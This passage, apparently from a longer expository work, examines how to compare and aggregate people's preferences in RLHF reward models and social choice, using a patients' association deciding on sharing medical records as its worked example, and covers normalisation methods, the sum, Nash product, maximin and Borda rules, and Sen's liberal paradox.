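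The theorem does not determine the weights either. If each supporter has weight a and each opponent has weight b, sharing wins when 60a is greater than 80b, or when a supporter's weight is more than four thirds of an opponent's. Harsanyi's conditions allow weights above or below that ratio.

Equal weights solve the problem only if someone has first fixed the scale for each person's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) states the theorem with the extra condition that society treats its members symmetrically, which gives a plain sum. But if a designer records Carla's utilities from 0 to 10 and everyone else's from 0 to 1, that sum gives Carla ten times the influence, although nothing about Carla has changed.

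Harsanyi's other assumptions are demanding too. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical article, cites John Broome's point that when people disagree about probabilities, society's preferences can't be coherent and also respect unanimous preferences. This problem arises when members disagree about how likely a leak is. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also supports averaging in RLHF only indirectly, because annotators compare definite answers rather than gambles.

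### Whether people's gains can be compared at all

Many economists have held that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no empirical meaning. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Yet people make such comparisons all the time. In List's example, a cook gives up on Marmite paté and makes chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the other, who loves it, will be only slightly disappointed.

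List accepts that evidence can't fix the common scale, but he doesn't think this rules out comparison. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that rival ways of translating a language can fit everything its speakers say and do. People still translate, because long-standing conventions settle which translation to use. List suggests that a convention for utility could give certain states ethical significance or assume a fixed link between utility and something observable.

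The association could follow the first suggestion by treating the loss of a job after a leaked diagnosis as equally bad for everyone. Each member would then say how her own expected gain or loss compares with that, which would make the members' answers comparable. But members could dispute this specific assumption. A retired member and one supporting three children might both object that losing a job is not equally bad for them.

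### How rescaling reverses the verdict

Designers often avoid the question by normalisation, rescaling everyone's scores by a common rule. The simplest version, range normalisation, sets the distance between each person's best and worst options to one unit.

| | Each of 60 supporters | Each of 40 opponents | Total for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | +1 | −2 | 60 − 80 = −20 |
| Range set to one unit | +1 | −1 | 60 − 40 = +20 |

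The members' preferences haven't changed, but the association now shares the records. With two options, range normalisation is equivalent to a majority vote, because it preserves which option each member prefers but not how strongly.

Variance normalisation rescales everyone's scores to the same variance. With two options it gives the same result as range normalisation, because two scores that are equally far apart also have equal variance. With more options the methods can give different results. Suppose two members, Dana and Eli, score ten ways of releasing the records. Dana gives 10 to the five she finds acceptable and 0 to the other five. Eli gives 10 to one option, 0 to another and 5 to the remaining eight. Dana rejects Eli's favourite, and Eli gives a 5 to every option Dana accepts.

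Both members' scores have a range of 10, so range normalisation doesn't change their relative sizes. Moving from an option Dana accepts to Eli's favourite would lower Dana's score by 10 and raise Eli's by 5, so Dana's preference wins. Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is 5 for Dana and about 2.24 for Eli. The same move now lowers Dana's score by 2 and raises Eli's by about 2.24, so Eli's preference wins. Range normalisation favours people who sort options into good and bad, because it ignores how scores are spread between the extremes.

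### Equal say against real differences

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively defends variance normalisation as the best way to give everyone an equal say. In its thought experiment, everyone starts out indifferent between all options and has the same amount of credit to spend on moving their scores apart. If the cost depends on the straight-line distance between the starting scores and the final ones, equal credit leads to equal variance. The defence is tentative because other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, including range normalisation.

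The argument for an equal say was developed mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to treat each theory fairly. One objection is that theories can't be treated unfairly, so a theory that implies little is at stake should be represented that way. This objection doesn't apply to moral patients such as people, who can be treated unfairly. The case for an equal say is therefore stronger for people than for theories.

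Sen doubted that any such rule is uniquely fair. He pointed out that one could give the worst option 0 and make each person's scores add up to 1, instead of setting everyone's range to 1. With four options, a member who dreads one and is indifferent between the others would score them 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. A member who loves one and is indifferent between the rest would score them 1, 0, 0 and 0, and so have three times the influence over the option she cares about. The article rejects this rule because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. That is a good reason to discard Sen's alternative, but it doesn't help choose between range and variance normalisation, since both treat mirror-image preferences alike.

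The main objection to equalising scales is that people differ in how much they have at stake. If 40 members could lose their jobs after a leak, while the other 60 would get a research newsletter a month earlier, range normalisation counts the two concerns equally. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub reports a stronger version by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argued that range normalisation is the only way to compare preferences between people and that it is unfair, so well-being can't consist in satisfying preferences. Weintraub disputes that it is the only way. The existence of variance normalisation also counts against that claim, although that method also erases the difference between the newsletter and the jobs.

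Part of the trouble comes from normalising each decision separately. A designer could instead set each member's scale using all the decisions the association might make for her. Suppose that, across those decisions, every member's best and worst outcomes are 4 original units apart. Dividing by 4 gives supporters +0.25 each and opponents −0.5 each, for a total of 15 − 20 = −5, so the records stay private. Members have equal ranges overall but can care more about some decisions than others. *Statistical normalization methods* favours this broad approach, partly because normalising each decision separately can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But the broad approach requires knowing how a decision compares with all the others a person might face, which is far more than most surveys collect.

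Using reported intensities without normalising them can let one member decide the matter for all 100. If a single supporter claimed a gain of 22 units rather than 1, the total would rise from −20 to +1. She might be exaggerating, or she might be what philosophers call a utility monster, someone whose preferences are so extreme that they outweigh everyone else's. A designer may reasonably limit her influence even if her report is true. But the normalised total of +20 then measures support under a rule for sharing influence, and presenting it as the members' total benefit would be a mistake.

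### What annotators' choices measure

RLHF relies on choices rather than ratings because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), people can't give a paragraph a meaningful number but can reliably say which of two answers is better. The standard reward model links its scores to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

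A gap of 1 between the scores means annotators choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps have meaning, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore have to choose the zero point themselves.

The unit comes from how often annotators hesitate or make mistakes, so it is a poor measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the formula gives both corrections about the same value.

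How much members hesitate can also change the result in the patients' case. Suppose each member's choice follows the formula, with a gap of +1 for supporters and −2 for opponents. Supporters then choose sharing 73% of the time and opponents 12% of the time, so 49% of all choices favour sharing. If members read the question more carefully and hesitate less, the gaps might triple to +3 and −6, and 57% of choices would then favour sharing. The reward model's ranking reverses because members choose more consistently, even though their gains and losses are the same.

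Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure the strength of preferences directly by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. They collected over 25,000 judgements, and the annotators reported that each judgement took about 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This result is encouraging but unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on amounts.

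Measuring values in money doesn't remove the problem of comparing people, because ten dollars matters less to someone rich. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which is variance normalisation again. This corrects for wealth and for a habit of naming large sums, but it also removes any difference in how much the annotators care overall. That loss matters less when learning a single developer's preferences, as Whitfill and Slocum were trying to do, than it would when learning the preferences of a group of patients.

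### Correcting for how each person uses a rating scale

When annotators do give ratings, they use the scale differently. One person's 60 out of 100 may be high praise, while another gives 80 to anything adequate. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, corrects for such habits after the developer has trained a reward model. The method needs several ratings from each person, along with a label that identifies whose they are. It then fits a line for each person:

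rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

The offset is how generously a person rates in general, and the slope is how much their ratings rise when the reward model's score rises by one.

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average. For example, if the line fitted to one person's ratings has a slope of 12 and the average slope is 8, PEBS uses a slope between the two. It weights her own slope by the variance of slopes across people divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty in her estimate. If the variance and the uncertainty are both 4, the weight is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and PEBS uses a slope of 10. With four times as many similar ratings, the uncertainty falls to 1, the weight rises to 0.8, and the slope becomes 11.2.

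Raj tested this on 1,394 participants in PRISM, the international survey. With one line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a person's rating was 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the shared line. Most of the improvement came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. This kind of correction helped even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores.

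PEBS needed about five ratings per person to outperform the shared line, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. It pulls estimates most strongly towards the average for people with few ratings, so if minorities are among them, it may understate unusual views that are real. In a related test on another dataset, where Raj corrected for prompts rather than raters, errors more than doubled with two of the underlying language models.

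The method also left the share of correctly predicted choices unchanged at 68.3%, as expected, since stretching or shifting one person's scores doesn't change their order. It could have a larger effect on a group, because one person's scores may outweigh another's when a designer adds them together.

But PEBS doesn't give designers a way to add them. If one patient's ratings rise by 20 points when another's rise by 5, the first may care four times as much or may use more of the scale. Raj found that the differences in slope were much larger than the noise in people's ratings, which suggests that the differences are stable, but they would be stable under either explanation. Dividing each person's ratings by their slope would treat the whole difference as a matter of how people use the scale.

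### Learning the average from anonymous choices

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs only the pooled choices that developers already collect, with no record of who made them. It addresses a bias in the standard method. That method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it doesn't generally recover people's average utility. In their example, 70% of users gain 1 unit from an answer and 30% lose a large amount. If the loss is 10 units, users lose 2.3 units on average, but about 51% of choices favour the answer, so the reward model scores it higher. A larger loss would barely change the choices, because the 30% already reject the answer almost every time.

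Aouad and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, the standard method gives people with firm views, whose choices are more predictable, less weight than a true average would. A person's weight depends on the variance of her choices, which is 0.25 when she chooses each side half the time but only about 0.01 when she chooses one side 99% of the time.

Standard training penalises the reward model more heavily the more confidently it predicts the wrong choice. The sign estimator instead checks only whether the model gave the higher score to the answer the person chose. A count of right and wrong predictions gives training no direction in which to improve, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that they gradually make steeper.

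The method ranks answers in the right order if people's differences from the average are symmetric, because the majority then prefers whichever answer in a pair is better on average. When two answers are equally good on average, each person who prefers A by some amount is balanced by someone who prefers B by the same amount, so choices split evenly. When A is better on average, it gets more than half of the choices.

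The researchers tested the estimator on 200 simulated people, created by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with summaries of real people's survey answers. They measured each reward model's error as its angle from the simulated population's average utility, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The standard method was off by 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. The reward model ranked 11.6% of answer pairs differently from the average under the standard method and 8.2% under the sign estimator. The simulated people did not meet the symmetry condition exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it, but results from real annotators would be more convincing.

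The patients' case is much less symmetric. The average is −0.2, so supporters are 1.2 units above it and opponents 1.8 below, and there are more supporters than opponents. When members rarely hesitate and 57% of choices favour sharing, the sign estimator also ranks sharing higher. For a single pair of options, it can only return the majority's choice, as the standard method does. Its advantage appears when a reward model must generalise from many different pairs. Even then, it recovers only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another.

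Aouad and colleagues also assume that the strength of different people's values can be compared. They want to recover an average measured in units of the noise in people's choices, and their model treats that noise as the same for everyone. In their test, a simulated person who chose more consistently therefore counted as caring more. Among real annotators, some of that consistency would come from reading carefully.

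### Giving a group agent a score

An organised group such as the patients' association is harder to place on a common scale than a person. List's account applies to people because it treats utility as a form of welfare that someone can experience only from the inside. On most accounts the association has no such experience, though philosophers dispute whether a group can have well-being without experience. Its board could still rank options and choose between gambles, which would give the association its own utility scale. But the conventions that link people's scales rely on shared human experiences, such as pain or the fear of losing a job.

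The obvious measures don't put a group's values on the same scale as an individual's. A unanimous board vote shows that the members agree, but not how much they care, since boards also vote unanimously on trivial matters. The amount an association would pay to keep a promise depends on its budget. If the board would give up a £10,000 grant rather than withdraw from a research partnership, it values the partnership more than the grant, but that doesn't show how the partnership compares with one patient's loss of privacy.

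Normalisation doesn't help either. If the association gets the same range as one member, it can't change the result, because the charter needs a weight of more than 20 units to reverse the outcome. If the association gets 100 units, one for each member, the charter prevails. The association's preferences give no reason to choose a weight of 19 over 21. A designer who enters 25 is deciding how much authority the charter has over the 40 members who object, so she needs to justify that authority to them.

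## Rules for weighing many people against few

Even when everyone's gains and losses are measured on one scale, a designer needs a rule for combining them. In the patients' association, 60 members gain from sharing the records and 40 lose, but each of the 40 loses twice as much as each of the 60 gains. The most familiar rule is to add up the gains and losses. Other rules give extra weight to small groups or to people who would end up badly off, and can lead to a different decision.

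### Four rules applied to the patients' case

Suppose an option gives n people the scores u₁, …, uₙ. Each rule turns these scores into one number, and the designer picks the option with the highest number.

The sum rule, which philosophers call utilitarian, adds the scores:

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The rationale is that a unit of benefit matters equally whoever receives it. How the units are spread makes no difference, so two people's gains of 1 each exactly make up for someone else's loss of 2.

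Equal group weight takes the average score within each group, m₁ to mₖ, and then averages the groups:

(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / k

Giving each group the same total weight prevents a large group from overruling a small one by numbers alone, much as the United States Senate gives every state two seats. If the two groups are 60 supporters of sharing and 40 opponents, each opponent counts one and a half times as much as each supporter.

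Maximin uses only the score of the worst-off person:

the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The rationale, usually associated with Rawls, is that the worst-off person has the strongest claim. If two options tie, a common refinement compares how the second-worst-off person fares under each, then the third, and so on.

The Nash product multiplies the scores:

u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

This rule, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies people's scores and so favours options that leave everyone with something. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but for one person from each half the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so the rule favours the first answer. Multiplying scores ranks options in the same order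 as adding their logarithms, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20.

The product doesn't work for gains and losses on their own, because a single zero makes the whole product zero and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) therefore uses only scores of 1 or more. To apply the rule to the patients, the designer has to assume how well off they were at the start. The table uses the same starting level for all of them and gives the Nash product as a sum of logarithms, first for sharing the records and then for keeping them private.

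| | Original units (+1 and −2) | Equal ranges (+1 and −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −20, keep private | +20, share |
| Equal group weight | −0.5, keep private | 0, tie |
| Maximin (change for the worst-off) | −2, keep private | −1, keep private |
| Nash product, starting at 3 | 83.2 against 109.9, keep private | 110.9 against 109.9, share |
| Nash product, starting at 2 | Opponents fall to zero, keep private | 65.9 against 69.3, keep private |

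In the original units, all four rules lead to keeping the records private. Once the designer gives every member the same range, which removes the difference in how much they have at stake, the rules give different results. The Nash product's result also depends on the starting level, because losing one unit takes away half of what a person has if she starts at 2, but only a third if she starts at 3. The result changes at a starting level of about 2.57, so a designer who chose a starting level only to make the formula work would also have chosen the outcome.

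Maximin also depends on starting levels, but only when they differ between people. Suppose the supporters are seriously ill and start at 1, while the opponents start at 10. In the original units, sharing raises the lowest score from 1 to 2, so maximin favours sharing even though 40 people lose 2 units each.

Three of the rules belong to one family. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, replace each score u with u^ρ/ρ, or with its logarithm when ρ is 0, and add up the results. Setting ρ to 1 gives the sum, and setting it to 0 gives the Nash product. As ρ becomes more negative, the rule approaches maximin. With equal ranges and a starting level of 3, the sum and the Nash product favour sharing, but at ρ = −1 sharing scores −35 and privacy −33.3, so the records stay private. The designer has to decide how much priority to give the badly off, because the members'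 scores don't determine it.

### Many small claims against one grave claim

The rules differ most in how they treat the number of people on each side. Suppose the number of opponents stays at 40 while more supporters join the association. In the original units, the sum favours sharing once there are more than 80 supporters. The Nash product, with everyone starting at 3, favours it once there are at least 153. No number of supporters is enough under maximin with equal starting levels, or under a rule that gives the two groups equal weight.

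Contractualist philosophers object that under the sum rule, enough trivial claims can outweigh one person's serious claim. In T. M. Scanlon's example from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television station's transmitter room, and he is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If each viewer's disappointment counts for something, a large enough audience makes it right to leave him there. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to leave him there however many people were watching.

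On Scanlon's view, a principle is unacceptable if someone could reasonably reject it. Each objection must be one person's own, not the combined objection of a crowd, so complaints are compared one person at a time. A simple version of this test, which considers only gains and losses, would keep the patients' records private, because the strongest complaint against sharing is a loss of 2 and the strongest complaint against privacy is a missed gain of 1. Moore and colleagues call the Nash product "contractualist" because of its link to bargaining, but Scanlon's objection applies to it too. If enough people gain, the Nash product lets their small gains outweigh a grave loss that leaves the victim with something.

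The main objection to comparing complaints one at a time is that numbers clearly matter in some cases. If a rescuer can save either one person or five others from death, all six have the same complaint, so one-at-a-time comparison gives no direct reason to save the five. Numbers also seem to matter when the harms are unequal but close, as in Preda's example of many people facing paralysis and one facing death. But if many slightly smaller harms can always outweigh a larger one, a long enough series of small steps implies that mild disappointment like the viewers' can outweigh a death if enough people feel it.

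One way to stop the series is to count a claim only if it is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many paralysed people could then outweigh one death, but no number of disappointed viewers could outweigh Jones. In the patients' case, a gain of 1 seems close enough to a loss of 2 for the number of patients to matter, whereas getting a newsletter a month earlier is probably too trivial to set against losing a job. This rule fits most people's judgements, but any cut-off will treat two almost equally serious claims very differently.

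Risk makes the objection harder to apply to data sharing. Suppose a release gives a million patients a small benefit, but one of them, whom nobody can identify in advance, will lose her job after a leak. Each patient faces a one-in-a-million risk, which she might reasonably accept, as people do when they drive to a shop. A contractualist who considers each patient's prospects can approve the release, but one who considers how things will turn out has to give priority to the patient who loses her job. Considering prospects seems better for risks that everyone shares. It gives less support to a release whose likely victims the association can already identify, such as members with a stigmatised illness.

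### Which rule people endorse

Moore and colleagues tested which of these rules matches people's intuitions. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department was considering three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger Nash product (132,651 against 10,201).

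When the Nash product and the sum gave different answers, 54% of responses from participants who saw only the numbers matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. Among participants who also saw charts, 67% to 76% of responses matched the Nash product. The preference for the product was stronger both with a chart that showed each proposal's sum as an area and with one that showed its product as a volume. Participants also preferred the Nash product to maximin when those two rules gave different answers.

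The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When the sum and the Nash product favoured the same proposal, 64% to 76% of responses matched it with charts, compared with only 42% without them. Guessing would be expected to produce 33%.

However, the experiment provides little guidance on weighing many people against few, because the groups were always the same size. Every proposal also left every group at least slightly better off, so participants never had to decide whether to impose a loss on some people to benefit others. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged them to choose balanced outcomes. The results are good evidence that people care about how gains are distributed, but they don't show what participants would choose in the case of the 60 supporters and 40 opponents.

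The choice between the sum and the Nash product may not matter often. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets. The rules gave different results in about 1.5% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas with the values for and against each action, and in 0.7% of cases in data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about driverless-car crashes. The researchers treat these figures as rough estimates because they depend heavily on how one turns each case into numbers.

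### The voting rule inside reward-model training

Developers who train a standard reward model choose a rule for weighing people, even if they don't intend to. As Aouad and colleagues noted, the method amounts to the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that reward models rank answers by this score. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the model can assign any reward to each answer.

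Training penalises the gap between the share of annotators who choose one answer over another and the share the model predicts. At the best fit, a small change to the score of answer A no longer reduces the total penalty. This requires the errors for A to cancel out, so that its predicted share, averaged over all alternatives Z, equals its actual share:

Borda score of A = average over Z of 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of Z))

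The right-hand side rises whenever A's score rises. It otherwise depends only on the scores of the alternatives, and every answer is compared with the same alternatives. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Suppose the association can again choose anonymous summaries, but the 60 supporters now rank full release first, summaries second and no release last. The 40 opponents rank summaries first, no release second and full release last. The table shows how many of the 100 members prefer each row's option to each column's.

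| | Full release | Summaries | No release | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | – | 60 | 60 | 60% | 2 |
| Summaries | 40 | – | 100 | 70% | 1 |
| No release | 40 | 0 | – | 20% | 0 |

A reward model trained on all the members' choices ranks summaries highest, because nobody puts them last. Many developers, however, replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, full release comes first, even though 40 of the 100 members like it least. The replacement looks like cleaning up noisy data, but it displaces summaries, a compromise that all 100 members prefer to no release.

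The Borda count can favour bland answers that few people dislike over distinctive answers that many people love. It is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models easily produce by rephrasing an answer. If annotators compare four almost identical versions of the full release instead of one, each version scores 54% and summaries score 52%, although no member has changed her mind. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide how similar answers must be for this to apply.

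A single score per answer can't represent every pattern of group preferences either. In the earlier voting cycle, matching the three majorities of 67, 68 and 65 members would require score gaps of 0.71, 0.75 and 0.62. But the gaps around any cycle of three scores must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model which distinguishes more finely between answers can worsen this problem by exposing more cycles. In the paper's tests, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total error.

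Real reward models also depart from the Borda count because the same parameters score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for simple reward models, training can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. This happens when fitting the other comparisons reduces the overall penalty more than fitting the unanimous one.

A developer who wants to use the Nash product usually lacks the necessary data. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposing views. The developer can't tell which from one comparison per person. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough, so asking each annotator a second question is an inexpensive way to improve the data.

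### Keeping disagreement among annotators

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much the method of handling disagreement between raters affects a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity of the models' own answers.

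| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote. Some of the improvement could come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings. But averaging worked nearly as well with only one rating per answer, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. An average reflects how strongly the minority disagrees, whereas a majority vote discards the minority's ratings.

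The toxicity scores in these results came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. They don't show that annotators in the minority were happier with the models. If a minority had rated harmless answers as toxic, or toxic answers as harmless, keeping its ratings would have represented its members just as faithfully but could have affected the toxicity scores differently.

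An older approach to disagreement is to draw at random from people's preferences. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) applies this to a scheme that matches patients who need a kidney, and their willing but incompatible donors, with other such pairs. When the scheme can save the same number of patients in more than one way, it needs a rule for choosing. Freedman and others had earlier asked 289 people to choose between fictional patients and pooled the answers into one score for each type of patient. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical heavy drinker scored 0.103, so the scheme would always choose the first patient in a tie, even though some respondents had preferred the second.

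Freedman instead estimated how preferences varied across respondents, and drew a new set of preferences at random whenever a patient and donor joined the scheme. In five-year simulations, the typical recipient under this method ranked 3.24 out of eight types of patient, where 1 is the most preferred, compared with 3.66 for the pooled score and 4.06 when all patients had equal priority. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. But the new method had an advantage, because Freedman ranked each recipient by the same randomly drawn preferences that it was designed to satisfy. The respondents' choices were also external preferences about who should live, so satisfying them is different from benefiting patients.

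A lottery can also resolve a voting cycle. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that finds a lottery which no alternative beats on average in a majority comparison. In the three-way cycle, it would choose the full release 36% of the time, no release 34% and summaries 30%. This suits a chatbot or an exchange that makes many decisions, because different views win at different times. The association can release its members' records only once, so 40 opponents who lost the lottery would have no later chance to win.

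### Training for the group a model serves worst

Some methods apply maximin to groups of annotators. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows why a single reward model can fail a small group. The model that best fits the feedback averages the groups' preferences, weighting each group by its share of the data. It therefore fits a group less well the more distinctive the group's preferences are and the less data the group provides. In one test on film reviews, the majority wanted positive answers and the minority wanted short ones. Standard training produced highly positive answers but did not account for the minority's preference.

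Their method trains a separate reward model for each group. It doesn't require data on who belongs to which group, because it alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each person's choices and refitting the models to those estimates. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' rewards.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start with known groups, such as countries, and train the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They look for the model that minimises

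the largest of loss₁, loss₂, …, lossₖ

Here each loss measures how badly the model predicts one group's choices. During training, each group has a weight that grows with its accumulated losses, so the model learns more from the groups it predicts worst. In tests on global survey opinions, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the gaps between groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they also explore combining the worst-case and average goals.

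However, the group with the largest loss isn't necessarily the worst off. If a group splits evenly on every question, its loss can't fall below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, even if the model predicts the split perfectly. The loss for a unanimous group can fall almost to zero. Training could therefore keep concentrating on the divided group even after the model's predictions for that group can no longer improve.

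Ramesh and colleagues also add each group's name to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. This personalisation avoids weighing groups against each other when each group can have a separate answer. The designer still has to choose between the groups for decisions that need a single answer, such as the release of pooled records.

### How group boundaries decide the result

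A more general objection to protecting groups is that whoever draws the boundaries can decide the outcome. If supporters and opponents form two groups, weighting the groups equally gives −0.5 in the original units. If the association instead recognises three sections of 20 supporters each and one section of 40 opponents, the group averages are +1, +1, +1 and −2, and their average is +0.25. The association now shares the records, although each member's gain or loss from sharing is the same as before.

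Depending on how the groups are drawn, maximin applied to group averages can also fail to protect the people it should. Suppose the members attend two hospitals, each with 30 supporters and 20 opponents, and everyone has the same range. The average change in each hospital is (30 − 20)/50 = +0.2, so maximin applied to the hospitals would favor sharing the records. Maximin applied to individuals would keep them private because the 40 opponents would lose from sharing.

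The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected suggest that this is a serious problem for demographic groups. On average, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement about toxicity within the gender, political and ethnic groups the study compared was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that does well by women on average may therefore do badly by many individual women.

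Inferring groups from people's choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, makes it more likely that members of a group want similar things. But the designer still has to choose how many groups to look for. If there are too few, people with rare views are absorbed into a larger group, and if there are as many groups as people, the training would follow whoever was hardest to satisfy. Designers can make the grouping less arbitrary by choosing the groups before seeing the results and checking whether other reasonable boundaries would change the decision. The plain sum doesn't depend on how people are grouped, but it does depend on who is included in the population, such as whether future patients count.

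### Whose preferences to collect

The same choice arises before training, when a developer can afford to ask people about only some of the answers. Ding and colleagues study a case in which a language model guesses everyone's preferences from short profiles, and the developer replaces some of the guesses with real choices. They score how well the data represent each person as 1 minus the average squared error of the remaining guesses. The priority of asking a person about a particular pair of answers is then approximately proportional to

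expected error removed × her weight × (her current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

A developer can give higher weights to people whose preferences matter more to the application, as students' preferences might for a tutoring system. A lower ρ gives more priority to people the data represent poorly. At ρ = −5, for example, someone with a score of 0.8 gets about 1.56 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.9, if their weights and expected errors are the same.

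Giving some people more weight can conflict with protecting those whom the data represents worst. Ding and colleagues tested the method on fictional people with synthetic preferences, replacing 20% of the guesses. They doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of these people, with ρ at 1. The favoured tenth's score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but this group took up over a third of the questions, and scores fell both on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 while keeping the double weight recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-represented tenth and 0.4 to 0.6 points on average, but somewhat reduced the favoured group's gain.

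These differences almost disappeared once the researchers trained a model on the data. They compared four combinations of weight and ρ in two of the collections, and each measure of how well the model predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing questions by this method rather than at random made a larger difference, of at least 0.37 points. A developer who wants to favour a group therefore can't assume that collecting more of its preferences is enough, and should check whether the trained model serves that group better.

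## Which choices belong to the person and which to the group

The rules for weighing people treat a score the same way whatever it is about. If 60 members of the patients' association feel strongly about whom another member tells about her illness, their feelings are counted along with hers. The alternative is to leave some choices out of the calculation. A person's personal sphere is the set of choices that her preference alone should decide, such as her religion or the colour of her walls. In the association, each member's sphere might include whether researchers receive her own record, while the members decide together which research to support.

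Group and individual values can still conflict when choices are divided this way. Giving people control over their personal spheres can conflict even with preferences that everybody shares, and a decision about one member's record can affect the other members.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it herself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more amused if Prude had to.

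| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does seems to be Prude's business, and she prefers nobody, so respecting her choice puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does seems to be Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it, so respecting his choice puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and the Pareto principle says that society should prefer whatever everybody prefers. The three rankings form a cycle, with every option ranked below another.

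The same problem can arise whenever two people each have the right to make a choice. Suppose one person has the right to decide between A and B, and prefers A, while another has the right to decide between C and D, and prefers C. If everyone prefers D to A and B to C, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Each person's preferences are still consistent if the first ranks the options D, A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, D, A. Sen proved that no rule can accept all possible preferences, obey the Pareto principle and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

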